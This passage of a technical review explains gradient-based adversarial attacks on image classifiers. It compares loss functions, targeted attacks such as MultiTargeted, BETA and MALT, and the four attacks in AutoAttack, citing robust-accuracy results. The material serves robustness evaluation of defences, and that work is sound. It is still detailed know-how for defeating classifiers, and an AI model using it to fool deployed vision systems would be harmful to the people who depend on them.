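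In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in trained networks. In one attack at ε = 8/255, a point with a cross-entropy of 1.196 failed to fool the network, while another with 1.057 succeeded. They then ran PGD on cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin loss, against six CIFAR-10 networks. On a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, PGD failed on 190 images that Carlini–Wagner broke, even though PGD's points had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than Carlini–Wagner's. Across the tests, 1.5% to 3% of images showed this mismatch between cross-entropy and success.

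The margin-based attack also misses some images that PGD on cross-entropy breaks. On a larger network, the margin-based attack broke 1.57% of test images that PGD did not, and PGD broke 1.84% that the margin-based attack did not. The margin has its maximum in the right place, but cross-entropy is sometimes easier to increase in a limited number of steps.

Because of this mismatch, the loss that an attack reaches is also a poor measure of robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two networks trained on adversarial examples and found average cross-entropies of 0.388 and 0.440 after 20 steps of PGD. Their loss curves were nearly identical throughout the attack, although the networks differed in robust accuracy.

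### Logits that are too large or too small

Multiplying every logit by ten leaves all the classifier's answers unchanged, but it can disable an attack that uses cross-entropy. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, true class first, the effect is as follows:

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − true-class probability | 0.14 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Margin | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sign rule ignores the gradient's size, so a small gradient does no harm by itself, but rounding can. Networks usually compute in single precision, where the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a true-class probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1. The coefficient of ∇z₁ in the cross-entropy gradient, p₁ − 1, then becomes zero. The runner-up's coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁹ survives, because single precision can store very small numbers near zero. The attack can still raise the runner-up's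 logit, but its gradient no longer includes the term for lowering the true one.

Multiplying the original logits by 100 reduces the runner-up's probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this coefficient rounds to zero too. The whole gradient and its sign are then zero, so the image doesn't move. The margin loss avoids this because its coefficients are 1 and −1 at any scale, although Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle defeat it as well.

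They tested the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, running 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 against 1,000 test images. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack rarely succeeded. Rescaling alone did not change the network's predictions, but it gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness.

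On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of the original images correctly. APGD and six versions of PGD all left accuracy at exactly 78.94% when they used cross-entropy. With the margin loss, the six versions of PGD lowered it much further, to between 40.21% and 42.30%. The seven attacks on cross-entropy agreed only because the step rule had almost no gradient to work with. The paper that proposed the network had claimed 43.17%, so its evaluation had not relied on a result like 78.94%.

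Very small logits also make the attack less effective. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab et al., 2021) studied a defence by Jin and Rinard whose logits were close to zero. Softmax then gives all classes similar probabilities, and the loss changes little from one iteration to the next. The gradient formula suggests that small logits also make the attack focus less on the runner-up. Dividing the logits in the example by ten reduces the runner-up's share of the weight from 84% to 39%, and the attack pushes almost equally towards every wrong class.

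Schwinn and colleagues divided the logits by their largest absolute value and multiplied them by a chosen constant before applying softmax. This lowered accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Their full loss, Jitter, also replaces cross-entropy with the distance between the softmax output and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the output so that the attack tries more of the wrong classes. These changes lowered accuracy further, to 7.54%.

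### The comparison on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 published models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They ran APGD, and PGD with three step sizes, with and without momentum. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The PGD row below gives results for the version with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which most often left the lowest accuracy.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
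|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss affected average robust accuracy more than the choice of optimiser did. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

But three models account for about three quarters of the gain from switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss. They are the network by Atzmon and colleagues; a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, where accuracy fell from 85.72% to 0.53%; and an MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues, where it fell from 20.27% to zero. On the other 40 models, the switch lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points on average, while keeping cross-entropy but switching from PGD to APGD lowered it by about 1.0. PGD did better with cross-entropy than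 with the margin loss on 17 of the 43 models, in most cases by less than a point.

For a typical model, then, the loss and the optimiser matter about equally. The loss has a larger average effect because cross-entropy fails almost completely on a few models. A new defence could be one of those few, so there is still a strong reason to try another loss on it.

The averages for margin and DLR also don't show how often each loss did better, or by how much. With the version of PGD in the table, the margin loss left lower accuracy on 37 models, usually by less than a point. DLR left lower accuracy on five, four of them by between 4.6 and 17.1 points, and the two losses tied on one. When Croce and Hein took the best result for each loss over all versions of PGD and APGD, the margin was never more than five points better than DLR on a single model, but was up to 21 points worse. The largest gap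 was on a defence by Wang and Zhang, where the best attack on the margin left 56.71% accuracy and the best on DLR left 35.15%.

Schwinn and colleagues found much the same on 19 CIFAR-10 models attacked with APGD. The margin loss was stronger than DLR on 16 of them, mostly by less than a percentage point, but on the defence with tiny logits, accuracy was 47.78% under the margin loss and 21.33% under DLR. DLR is therefore most useful as protection against a severe failure of the attack, and using it alone will usually give a slightly higher accuracy than using the margin loss. For the few models trained against ℓ2 attacks, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses.

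Cross-entropy is still a weaker attack loss than DLR on recent networks. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-100 networks published in 2023 and 2024, under the usual threat model with ε = 8/255. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy under attack from 48.18% to 43.88% on one network and from 43.84% to 40.32% on another, with no change in run time.

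### Changing the loss during a run

Different losses fail on different images, so several attacks use more than one loss in the same run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) compared three such attacks with equal compute.

The first is GAMA, a guided margin attack by Sriramanan and colleagues. It adds a second term to the margin loss. This term grows as the network's output moves away from its output on the original image, and its weight starts at 50 times that of the margin and falls to zero over the first quarter of the iterations. The attack therefore begins by changing the output in any direction it can, then maximises the margin loss alone.

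Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition (MD) attack splits the margin loss into its two logits, the true class's and the runner-up's. For the first half of a run, it either lowers the true-class logit or raises the runner-up's, and then it uses the full margin. The next restart begins with the other logit. Ma and colleagues argue that one logit's gradient can be much larger than the other's and can then determine the attack's direction on its own.

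Antoniou and colleagues tried something simpler. They divided 100 steps of ordinary PGD into equal stages, used a different standard loss in each, and began every stage where the previous one had ended. The step size stayed at ε/4 and there were no restarts. These are the average results on their 15 CIFAR-10 networks:

| How the attack used its 100 steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 58.47% |
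| Margin throughout | 56.95% |
| Margin, then DLR | 56.94% |
| Margin, then cross-entropy | 56.20% |
| Separate 50-step runs on cross-entropy and margin, successes pooled | 56.08% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 55.80% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin, then DLR | 55.76% |

Going from cross-entropy to the margin loss also beat either loss alone on all ten CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks tested. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.1 points more than the better single loss.

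Running cross-entropy and the margin loss separately, each for half the iterations, lowered accuracy by 0.87 points compared with the margin loss alone, so about three quarters of the gain came from trying both losses. Starting the second run from the first one's end point lowered accuracy by another 0.28 points. The order also matters, plausibly because cross-entropy first moves the image towards a region where the scores of several wrong classes have risen, and the margin loss then concentrates on the class closest to overtaking the correct one. Following the margin loss with DLR did not help, because the two have almost the same gradient near the decision boundary.

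GAMA and MD give much the same results as alternation. With 100 steps and one start, GAMA averaged 55.76% on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and MD averaged 55.73%. When Antoniou and colleagues gave their three-loss attack the same step schedules, it averaged 0.13 points lower than GAMA and 0.12 points lower than MD. More than half of the three-loss attack's lead over GAMA came from one network.

GAMA's average is 1.2 points lower than fixed-step PGD's on the margin loss. Some of that gap comes from GAMA's shrinking steps, but the same schedule improved the alternating attack by only about 0.13 points, so most of the gain probably comes from the loss. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that GAMA and MD may work mainly because they change the loss partway through. Their own attack does as well without guidance from the original output and without separating the two logits. They add that confirming this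 explanation for GAMA would need further experiments.

### Eight losses in one attack

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) combines eight losses at every step. The attack keeps a small set of altered copies of the image. For each loss, it takes the highest value that any copy has reached, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. It replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that it can follow a gradient. One copy can have the highest value for several losses, so the attack doesn't need a separate copy for each loss. It updates the copies using APGD.

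They tested the joint attack on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models. With five copies and 50 iterations, it broke between 1.9% and 3.8% more of the test images than APGD on cross-entropy with five restarts. But cross-entropy is the weakest of the standard losses. Eight separate APGD runs, one for each loss, did about as well when their successes were pooled. The two approaches differed by at most 0.2 points on every model, and neither was consistently ahead. The joint attack's advantage is that it needs less computation, because it used five copies instead of eight separate runs.

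A single copy came within 0.5 points of the eight separate runs on every model while using about an eighth as many gradients through the network. It also beat an attack on the margin loss by 0.1 to 2.1 points with a tenth as many steps, even though that attack used a newer optimiser (ACG) and five restarts of 100 steps each.

The choice of losses explains much of this. Four of the eight losses are cross-entropy, a variant of it, the margin and DLR, and the other four came from automated searches over formulas. Guo and colleagues tested a smaller version of their attack on four models, using only cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, and it did slightly worse than APGD with cross-entropy alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, it broke 31.19% of the images, against 31.43% for APGD. A version with three of the searched losses broke 33.51%, the same as the attack with all eight losses and five copies.

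So combining losses is not enough by itself. Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR worked well when Antoniou and colleagues used them one after another, but not when this attack optimised them together. Antoniou and colleagues also found that the strength of a fixed weighted sum of cross-entropy and the margin depended on the weights.

The searched formulas are hard to interpret. Two of them don't use the true class and rise as the network's confidence in its top answer falls. This can still work, because the top answer is the correct one until the attack succeeds, and the attack can stop as soon as another class scores highest.

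### A loss from 2026

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), an attack that Liu, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2026, also works in stages, but it uses probabilities instead of logits. It first lowers the probability of the true class. Each later stage aims to widen the gap between the most likely wrong class and the true class, while lowering the probability of another leading class so that this probability shifts to the most likely wrong class. After five stages, the cycle starts again from the point reached.

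They gave every attack 500 steps per image and tested it on ResNet-34 networks trained in four ways. APGD divided its steps between ten restarts, while the others used a single run. On CIFAR-10, the average shares of images broken were:

| Attack | Images broken |
|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% |
| APGD | 50.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner (margin loss) | 52.5% |
| SDM | 54.3% |

SDM beat APGD by 4.2 points, but the older margin-based attack beat APGD by 2.4. SDM therefore improved on the older loss by 1.8 points, and by 1.4 points on a wider network. The ranking of the older losses also depended on the training method. On a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training, PGD on cross-entropy had a success rate of 56.55% and the margin-based attack 56.28%. On one trained with a variant called MART, the rates were 48.47% for PGD and 53.70% for the margin-based attack.

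SDM was most useful at small and moderate perturbation sizes. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, it led APGD by 1.5 points at ε = 8/255, but APGD was slightly ahead at 16/255 and above. SDM also needs more settings than APGD. Liu, Hu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and they warn that a new architecture or dataset may need different values.

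## What do targeted attacks find that untargeted attacks miss?

When an untargeted attack uses cross-entropy or the margin loss, the wrong class it moves towards depends largely on its starting point. In a targeted attack, the evaluator chooses in advance which wrong class the model should be made to output. Any wrong answer counts as an error in a robustness test, so the evaluator can run a targeted attack towards each wrong class and count an input as an error if any of them succeeds.

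### One run for each wrong class

Gowal and colleagues call this attack MultiTargeted. It follows the PGD procedure described earlier but changes the surrogate loss at every restart. For an image with true class y, a run towards class t maximises a single logit difference:

z_t − z_y

With ten classes, there are nine wrong classes to target, so nine restarts cover each one once. Further restarts cycle through them again. To save time, the evaluator can target only the T wrong classes with the highest logits.

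A classifier with one input and three classes shows why this can help. Class 0 is correct, the logits are linear, and the attacker may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1. Gowal and colleagues give the example as a drawing, which these numbers fit:

z₁ − z₀ = 0.8δ − 1

z₂ − z₀ = −1.2δ − 1

Class 1 comes closest to the true class at δ = 1, where it is still 0.2 behind. Class 2 overtakes the true class when δ falls below about −0.83. The margin loss is the higher of the two lines, so it forms a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. A run that starts to the right of 0 climbs to δ = 1 and stays there, where the classifier is still correct, while a run that starts to the left climbs to δ = −1 and succeeds. Each random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and at least one of two starts succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one of its two runs on class 1, which always fails, and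 the other on class 2, which succeeds from any starting point.

In a more extreme version of the drawing, class 2 is ahead of class 1 only near the left edge, and at least one of two untargeted restarts succeeds 25% of the time. Each start has about a 13% chance of success.

Gowal and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, drawing the weights and biases between −1 and 1. Where an adversarial example existed, MultiTargeted always found one in two runs, and untargeted PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. Call a wrong class reachable if some allowed input gives it a higher logit than the true class. When both wrong classes were reachable, untargeted PGD never failed. When only one was, it succeeded 92.39% of the time. (Together, the two percentages imply that about half of the vulnerable cases had a single reachable class.)

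This happens because, in the V, each wrong class's score starts below the true class's and the difference between them changes linearly, so a wrong class can overtake the true class at only one end of the interval. If both wrong classes are reachable, whichever end the attack climbs to is adversarial, but if only one is, the other can lead the attack to the wrong end. With more than three classes, untargeted PGD also did worse when fewer of them were reachable. This is a problem for evaluators because a good defence leaves few classes reachable.

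### When one run per class is certain to succeed

For linear models the advantage is a theorem. Suppose that S(x) is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed inputs stays inside the set, as it does in an ℓ∞ ball. Suppose also that the logits are linear functions of the input everywhere in S(x). Then MultiTargeted finds the highest possible margin within C − 1 restarts, where C is the number of classes, and so finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. The proof starts from the fact that two maxima can change places:

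maximum over x′ of [ maximum over t of (z_t − z_y) ] = maximum over t of [ maximum over x′ of (z_t − z_y) ]

An attack on the margin loss works on the left-hand side, and MultiTargeted works on the right-hand side. Each z_t − z_y is linear in x′, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum lower than its global one. Given enough steps, each MultiTargeted run therefore reaches the maximum for its class from any start, and the highest of the C − 1 results is the maximum margin loss. The margin loss itself is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have separate peaks at the edges of the set, like the two ends of the V, and gradient ascent can get stuck at a lower one. Cross-entropy on a linear model has the same problem.

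For a linear model, one FGSM step of size ε towards each class would be enough to find an adversarial example in the ℓ∞ ball, if one exists. Deep networks are not linear, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

Gowal and colleagues show that when the threat model is not convex, neither MultiTargeted nor an attack using the margin loss is always better for the same amount of computation. Their example is a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, where the set of allowed inputs has an irregular shape. In one version, more starting points lead to the worst case under the margin loss than under MultiTargeted. Shifting the original input slightly reverses the result. This matters mainly for less common threat models, because the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls are convex.

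Even in a convex ball, a deep network's logit difference z_t − z_y can have many peaks, and a targeted run can stop at a low one. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the linear result carries over as long as the logits produced by all the allowed inputs form a convex set. This condition seems too weak. A logit difference could rise, fall and rise again along a line of inputs, and its values would still fill one unbroken interval, which is convex. A run that started near the lower peak would still stop there.

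They also claim, more cautiously, that MultiTargeted should do well on networks that are close to linear within the ball, as adversarially trained networks often are. To check this, they collected the gradients of each logit at 100 random points around each of ten test images. In a linear model, the gradient of a logit is the same everywhere, so the closer the gradients come to lying along a few directions, the more linear the network. By this measure, three CIFAR-10 networks were more linear than three MNIST networks.

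There is similar evidence for larger networks. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, moved test images towards the edge of the ball in 100 small steps and measured how much the gradient changed, on one CIFAR-100 network and one ImageNet network. The gradient changed very little when the steps were in random directions. In the direction that raises the loss, each step changed the gradient only slightly, but the changes accumulated. The logits looked less linear around one of the images that AutoAttack had failed to break, and Melamed and colleagues conjecture that the network is less linear where adversarial examples are hard to find. If so, the near-linear approximation is least accurate for the images that determine whether one attack beats another.

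### The same number of gradients

Running a targeted attack on each of nine classes takes nine times as much computation as one untargeted run, so a fair comparison has to give the untargeted attack the same total computation. Gowal and colleagues made this comparison on the three public networks where they had also tuned ordinary PGD. Each attack used 180,000 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST.

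| Network | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted | Images broken by MultiTargeted, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 46 more |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 63 more |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% | 22 fewer |

If anything, the comparison favours untargeted PGD, because Gowal and colleagues tuned it for each network and ran MultiTargeted with one fixed recipe.

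On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack fooled the network on hardly any images that the targeted attack missed. Gowal and colleagues combined PGD, MultiTargeted and a third attack that alternates between the two, counting an image as vulnerable if any of the three succeeded. On each of two networks, this added only two vulnerable images to those found by MultiTargeted alone, but 48 and 65 to those found by PGD alone. A single run towards each class was also more effective than hundreds of untargeted restarts. On three of the four CIFAR-10 networks they studied, targeting just the two most likely wrong classes clearly beat PGD with the same budget. The exception was the network from Mądry and colleagues.

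Untargeted PGD does better on MNIST because MultiTargeted has to divide its restarts between the classes. Untargeted PGD made 1,800 attempts on each image, while MultiTargeted made 200 towards each of nine classes. The number of attempts matters little on a nearly linear network, where almost any start will do, but it matters more on a network with many separate peaks. Suppose that only one class is reachable and that a start has a 0.1% chance of reaching it under either attack. The chance of at least one success is 83.5% with 1,800 starts and 18.1% with 200. Targeting then helps only if it makes each start roughly nine times as likely to succeed.

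Gowal and colleagues tested this explanation on three MNIST networks, one of them much smaller and closer to linear. The table shows accuracy after attacks of 1,000 steps.

| MNIST network | PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per class | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
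| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

With equal budgets, MultiTargeted outperformed PGD only on the small network. On the two larger networks, it performed about as well as PGD once it had nine times the budget, which gave it as many restarts for each target class as PGD had in total. This pattern is what the explanation predicts, though three networks are a small sample.

The choice of attack can also change which of two defences looks better. Gowal and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-152 with a variant that has extra "denoise" blocks. Another group had trained both networks on ImageNet, using attacks towards randomly chosen classes at ε = 16/255. The denoise network had higher accuracy under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted, so the apparent advantage came from the weakness of untargeted PGD. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the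 denoise network has fewer reachable classes, and untargeted PGD does worst when few classes are reachable. They add that their finding doesn't necessarily contradict the original results, which concerned random targets. A defence can make a random class harder to reach without protecting the image against every class.

### Which guarantee comes from the loss?

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) later derived nearly the same attack without assuming a linear network. The argument starts from the reason cross-entropy works in ordinary training. Cross-entropy is at least 0.69 whenever the classifier is wrong, so up to a constant factor it is an upper bound on the classification error. Training that brings cross-entropy close to zero must therefore reduce the errors too.

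An attacker wants to increase the error, but cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error rises too. Cross-entropy can be highest at a point in the ball that the classifier gets right, as in the earlier example with two inputs and three classes.

Robey and colleagues propose maximising z_j − z_y separately for each wrong class j and keeping the highest result. As with the margin loss, for any network, a positive result means the attack has found an adversarial example and a negative result means none exists. In the example with two inputs, where maximising cross-entropy had failed, a run towards either wrong class reaches a margin of about +0.13.

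Robey and colleagues present this as an extension of the linear theorem to deep networks, but that theorem, from Gowal and colleagues, guarantees that gradient ascent will reach the maximum. Robey and colleagues' result guarantees that the maximum, once reached, shows whether the image is vulnerable, but not that gradient ascent on a deep network will reach it. The result is an argument against cross-entropy, but not for targeted attacks over the ordinary margin loss. The two sides of the equation above are equal for any network, so the highest margin in the ball is the same whether or not the attack fixes the class. The case for fixing the class still depends on how the optimiser behaves.

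Robey and colleagues' attack, BETA (best targeted attack), keeps one altered copy of the image for each wrong class, improves each copy with a standard optimiser, and returns the one with the highest margin. This is close to MultiTargeted with one restart per class. They tested BETA with 30 steps per class on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. AutoAttack reduced accuracy further on all nine, but only by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, or 3 to 17 images out of 10,000, and BETA was 5.11 times faster on average.

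Robey and colleagues describe this as matching AutoAttack, which is fair for most purposes, but it is weaker evidence for their formulation. They also ran APGD with a targeted loss, again for 30 steps, and it reduced accuracy more than BETA did on eight of the networks and by the same amount on the ninth. BETA probably comes so close to AutoAttack because it attacks the classes one by one, which targeted APGD already did.

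### A targeted form of DLR

The targeted loss in that comparison comes from Croce and Hein, who adapted their DLR loss so that it aims at a chosen class. The obvious way would be to put the target's logit in place of the runner-up's and leave the denominator alone. But if the target happened to be the class with the third-highest logit, the loss would be (z₃ − z₁)/(z₁ − z₃). This is −1 whatever the logits are, so its gradient is zero. They therefore changed the denominator:

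targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / [ z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 ]

Here z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits at the current point. If the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the loss is −0.44 when the target is the second class, −0.89 when it is the third and −1.11 when it is the fourth. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves these values unchanged, as with untargeted DLR. The formula needs at least four classes.

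Croce and Hein ran APGD on the targeted and untargeted versions of the DLR loss. The targeted attack made one run towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and the untargeted attack made five runs. Excluding MNIST, the targeted attack lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks. On the 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the median difference was about 2.8 percentage points, and on three of them it was between 11.7 and 12.5. The targeted attack computed 80% more gradients, but four extra untargeted runs would be unlikely to close gaps of that size.

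MNIST was again the exception. The targeted attack was weaker than the untargeted one on six of the nine MNIST networks, stronger on two and equally strong on one, even though it had a larger budget. Gowal and colleagues found the same reversal using a different loss and optimiser.

### Getting most of the gain from one run

An untargeted attack that avoided settling on the wrong class would need much less compute than targeted attacks. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity reported in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* that changing only the beginning of the untargeted attack recovers most of the difference in attack success. APGD computes a first gradient before its main loop starts. Their variant A uses cross-entropy for that gradient and untargeted DLR after that.

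Variant A+ adds a few steps before the main loop. At each one, it finds the class with the tenth-highest logit and minimises the targeted DLR loss for that class. It switches to untargeted DLR once the tenth-ranked class mostly stops changing between steps.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe these steps as pushing away from the tenth class, which sounds like an odd way to cause an error. The formula gives a better idea of why it might work. While the classifier is still right, the quantity being maximised is

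(z₁ − z₁₀) / [ z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 ]

This ratio rises when z₃ or z₄ rises, because the denominator shrinks. It also rises when z₁ falls, because z₁₀ is lower than the average of z₃ and z₄. The extra steps therefore lower the true class's logit and raise those of the third- and fourth-placed classes, so the DLR steps begin with more than one wrong class within reach.

They ran each attack for 100 steps per run. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images, the results were:

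| Attack | Accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Variant B (DLR first, then cross-entropy) | 69.55% | 274 s |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Variant A+ closed 84% of the gap between untargeted DLR and the targeted attack, in about a seventh of the targeted attack's time. The remaining gap was 15 images out of 10,000. Pooling the two attacks' successes gave 67.25%, so A+ found a few adversarial examples that the targeted attack missed.

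Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested 12 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On every network, variant A beat untargeted DLR and A+ beat A, but targeted APGD was still the strongest individual attack. Its lead over A+ was at most 0.18 points on 11 networks and 0.70 on the SVHN network. The time A+ saved depended on the number of restarts. It was five to eight times faster than the targeted attack on the eight networks where it had one restart, but less than twice as fast on the four where it had five.

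So A+ is a sensible attack for quick checks while developing a defence. For a final figure, the evaluation should break every image that can be broken, so it is better to use A+ alongside the targeted attack than in place of it.

The saving matters more for large test sets. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assembled a million images for testing ImageNet networks and found a significant gap between the robustness measured on them and on the usual test set. At 100 steps per run, one untargeted run per image takes 100 million gradients for the whole set, while nine targeted runs per image take 900 million.

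Their own attack, the probability margin attack, mixes the two approaches inside the loss. It maximises p_max − p_y, the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. The gradient of this loss works out as

p_y · (gradient of untargeted cross-entropy) + p_max · (gradient of targeted cross-entropy)

Targeted cross-entropy here means log p_max, which rises as the leading wrong class gains probability. For logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weights p_y and p_max are 0.86 and 0.12, so at first the attack mostly pushes towards every wrong class at once. As p_max approaches p_y near the decision boundary, the weights approach equality and the contributions of the other classes cancel, until the gradient points in the same direction as that of the ordinary margin loss, towards a single wrong class.

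Xie and colleagues report that their attack consistently beat existing individual attacks on 29 adversarially trained networks. But as with cross-entropy, very large logits can make the formula's gradient vanish.

### Hundreds of classes

The theorem requires a run towards every wrong class. At 100 steps per run, this takes 900 gradients per image on CIFAR-10, 9,900 on CIFAR-100 and 99,900 on ImageNet. When there are many classes, evaluators therefore target only some of them. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack use the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

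A high logit isn't always the best sign of an easy target. Suppose that one wrong class is 2 behind the true class and another is 4 behind. If each unit of movement closes the first gap by 1 and the second by 5, the attack has to move 2 units to reach the first class but only 0.8 to reach the second. Melamed and colleagues built their attack, MALT, on this idea. It ranks the wrong classes by

(z_y − z_t) / (length of the gradient of z_y − z_t)

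and targets those with the smallest values. For a linear classifier, this ratio is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the point where class t overtakes the true class. Their experiments used ℓ∞ balls instead. There, the speed at which a linear gap closes is the sum of the absolute gradient entries and not the gradient's ordinary length, so the ranking is only approximate even before the network's curvature comes in.

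MALT computes the ratio for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs APGD with targeted DLR towards the nine with the best ratios. On two ImageNet images that had survived AutoAttack, it succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, which an attack on only the top nine logits would have missed.

Such images turned out to be rare:

| Dataset | Networks | Extra images broken, compared with AutoAttack |
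|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 4 | 0 to 7 out of 10,000 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 5 | 1 to 3 out of 5,000 |

Melamed and colleagues report that MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke. To exclude chance differences between runs, they counted an extra success only if MALT's target class was outside the top nine classes.

They also stress that MALT is about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet. By their count, an image that survives every attack takes 9,727 forward or backward passes with AutoAttack and 1,900 with MALT. But targeted APGD on the nine highest logits would take 1,800 by itself. MALT is faster because it leaves out AutoAttack's other three attacks, one of which takes 5,000 passes. MALT's ranking adds only 100 passes and gains a few more successes.

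These results suggest that nine targets chosen by logit are nearly as good as nine chosen more carefully, but they don't show that nine are enough. On one ImageNet network, Melamed and colleagues extended the ranking from 100 classes to all 1,000, and accuracy stayed at 59.84%, but the attack still targeted only nine of them. An image that survives this test could still have an adversarial example in any of the other 990 classes.

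## Is a fixed ensemble of attacks enough?

Every attack described so far works well on some networks and badly on others, and an evaluator can't know in advance which will fail on a new defence. AutoAttack reduces the risk of relying on an attack that fails by running the same four attacks on every network and counting an image as successfully attacked if any of the four succeeds.

### The four attacks

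Croce and Hein chose attacks that search in different ways, so that a network that defeats one is less likely to defeat the others:

| Attack | What it looks for | Effort per image | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | Any error inside the ball | 1 run of 100 iterations | Yes |
| APGD on targeted DLR | One chosen wrong class inside the ball | 9 runs of 100 iterations | Yes |
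| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that reaches one chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 iterations | Yes |
| Square Attack | Any error inside the ball | 1 run of 5,000 queries | No |

Croce and Hein kept the untargeted attack on cross-entropy partly because it worked best against defences that add randomness.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) comes from earlier work by Croce and Hein. It searches for the nearest point where the predicted class changes, whereas APGD searches inside the ball for points that raise a loss. FAB treats the gap between the true class's logit and the target's as a linear function of the pixels, which makes the boundary between the two classes flat, and calculates the shortest move to that boundary. When distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, the length of this move is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. For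 example, if an image has two pixels and the gap is 0.2 with gradient (3, −1), the sum is 4, so lowering the first pixel by 0.05 and raising the second by 0.05 closes the gap.

A real network isn't linear, so the move usually ends slightly off the boundary. FAB then repeats the calculation from the new point, with a bias towards the original image to limit drift. Once it finds a misclassified point, it steps part of the way back and searches for a closer one. The image counts as broken if the closest adversarial point found lies within ε.

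FAB needs no step size, because the linear calculation gives the length of each move. Large logits don't affect it either, because multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies both the gap and its gradient by ten, which leaves the move unchanged. The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every iteration, which takes too much computation on ImageNet, with its thousand classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one target. It also lowered accuracy more than the untargeted version on 29 of the 32 networks outside MNIST on which Croce and Hein compared the two.

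Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses only the scores that the classifier returns. It starts by adding stripes that move every pixel of the image to the edge of the ball. It then picks a square patch at random, sets each colour channel in the patch to its upper or lower limit, and queries the classifier. The attack keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error, and undoes it otherwise. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the first squares are about 29 pixels wide, and later ones are smaller. The schedule for shrinking them assumes 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000, so it never reaches the smallest squares.

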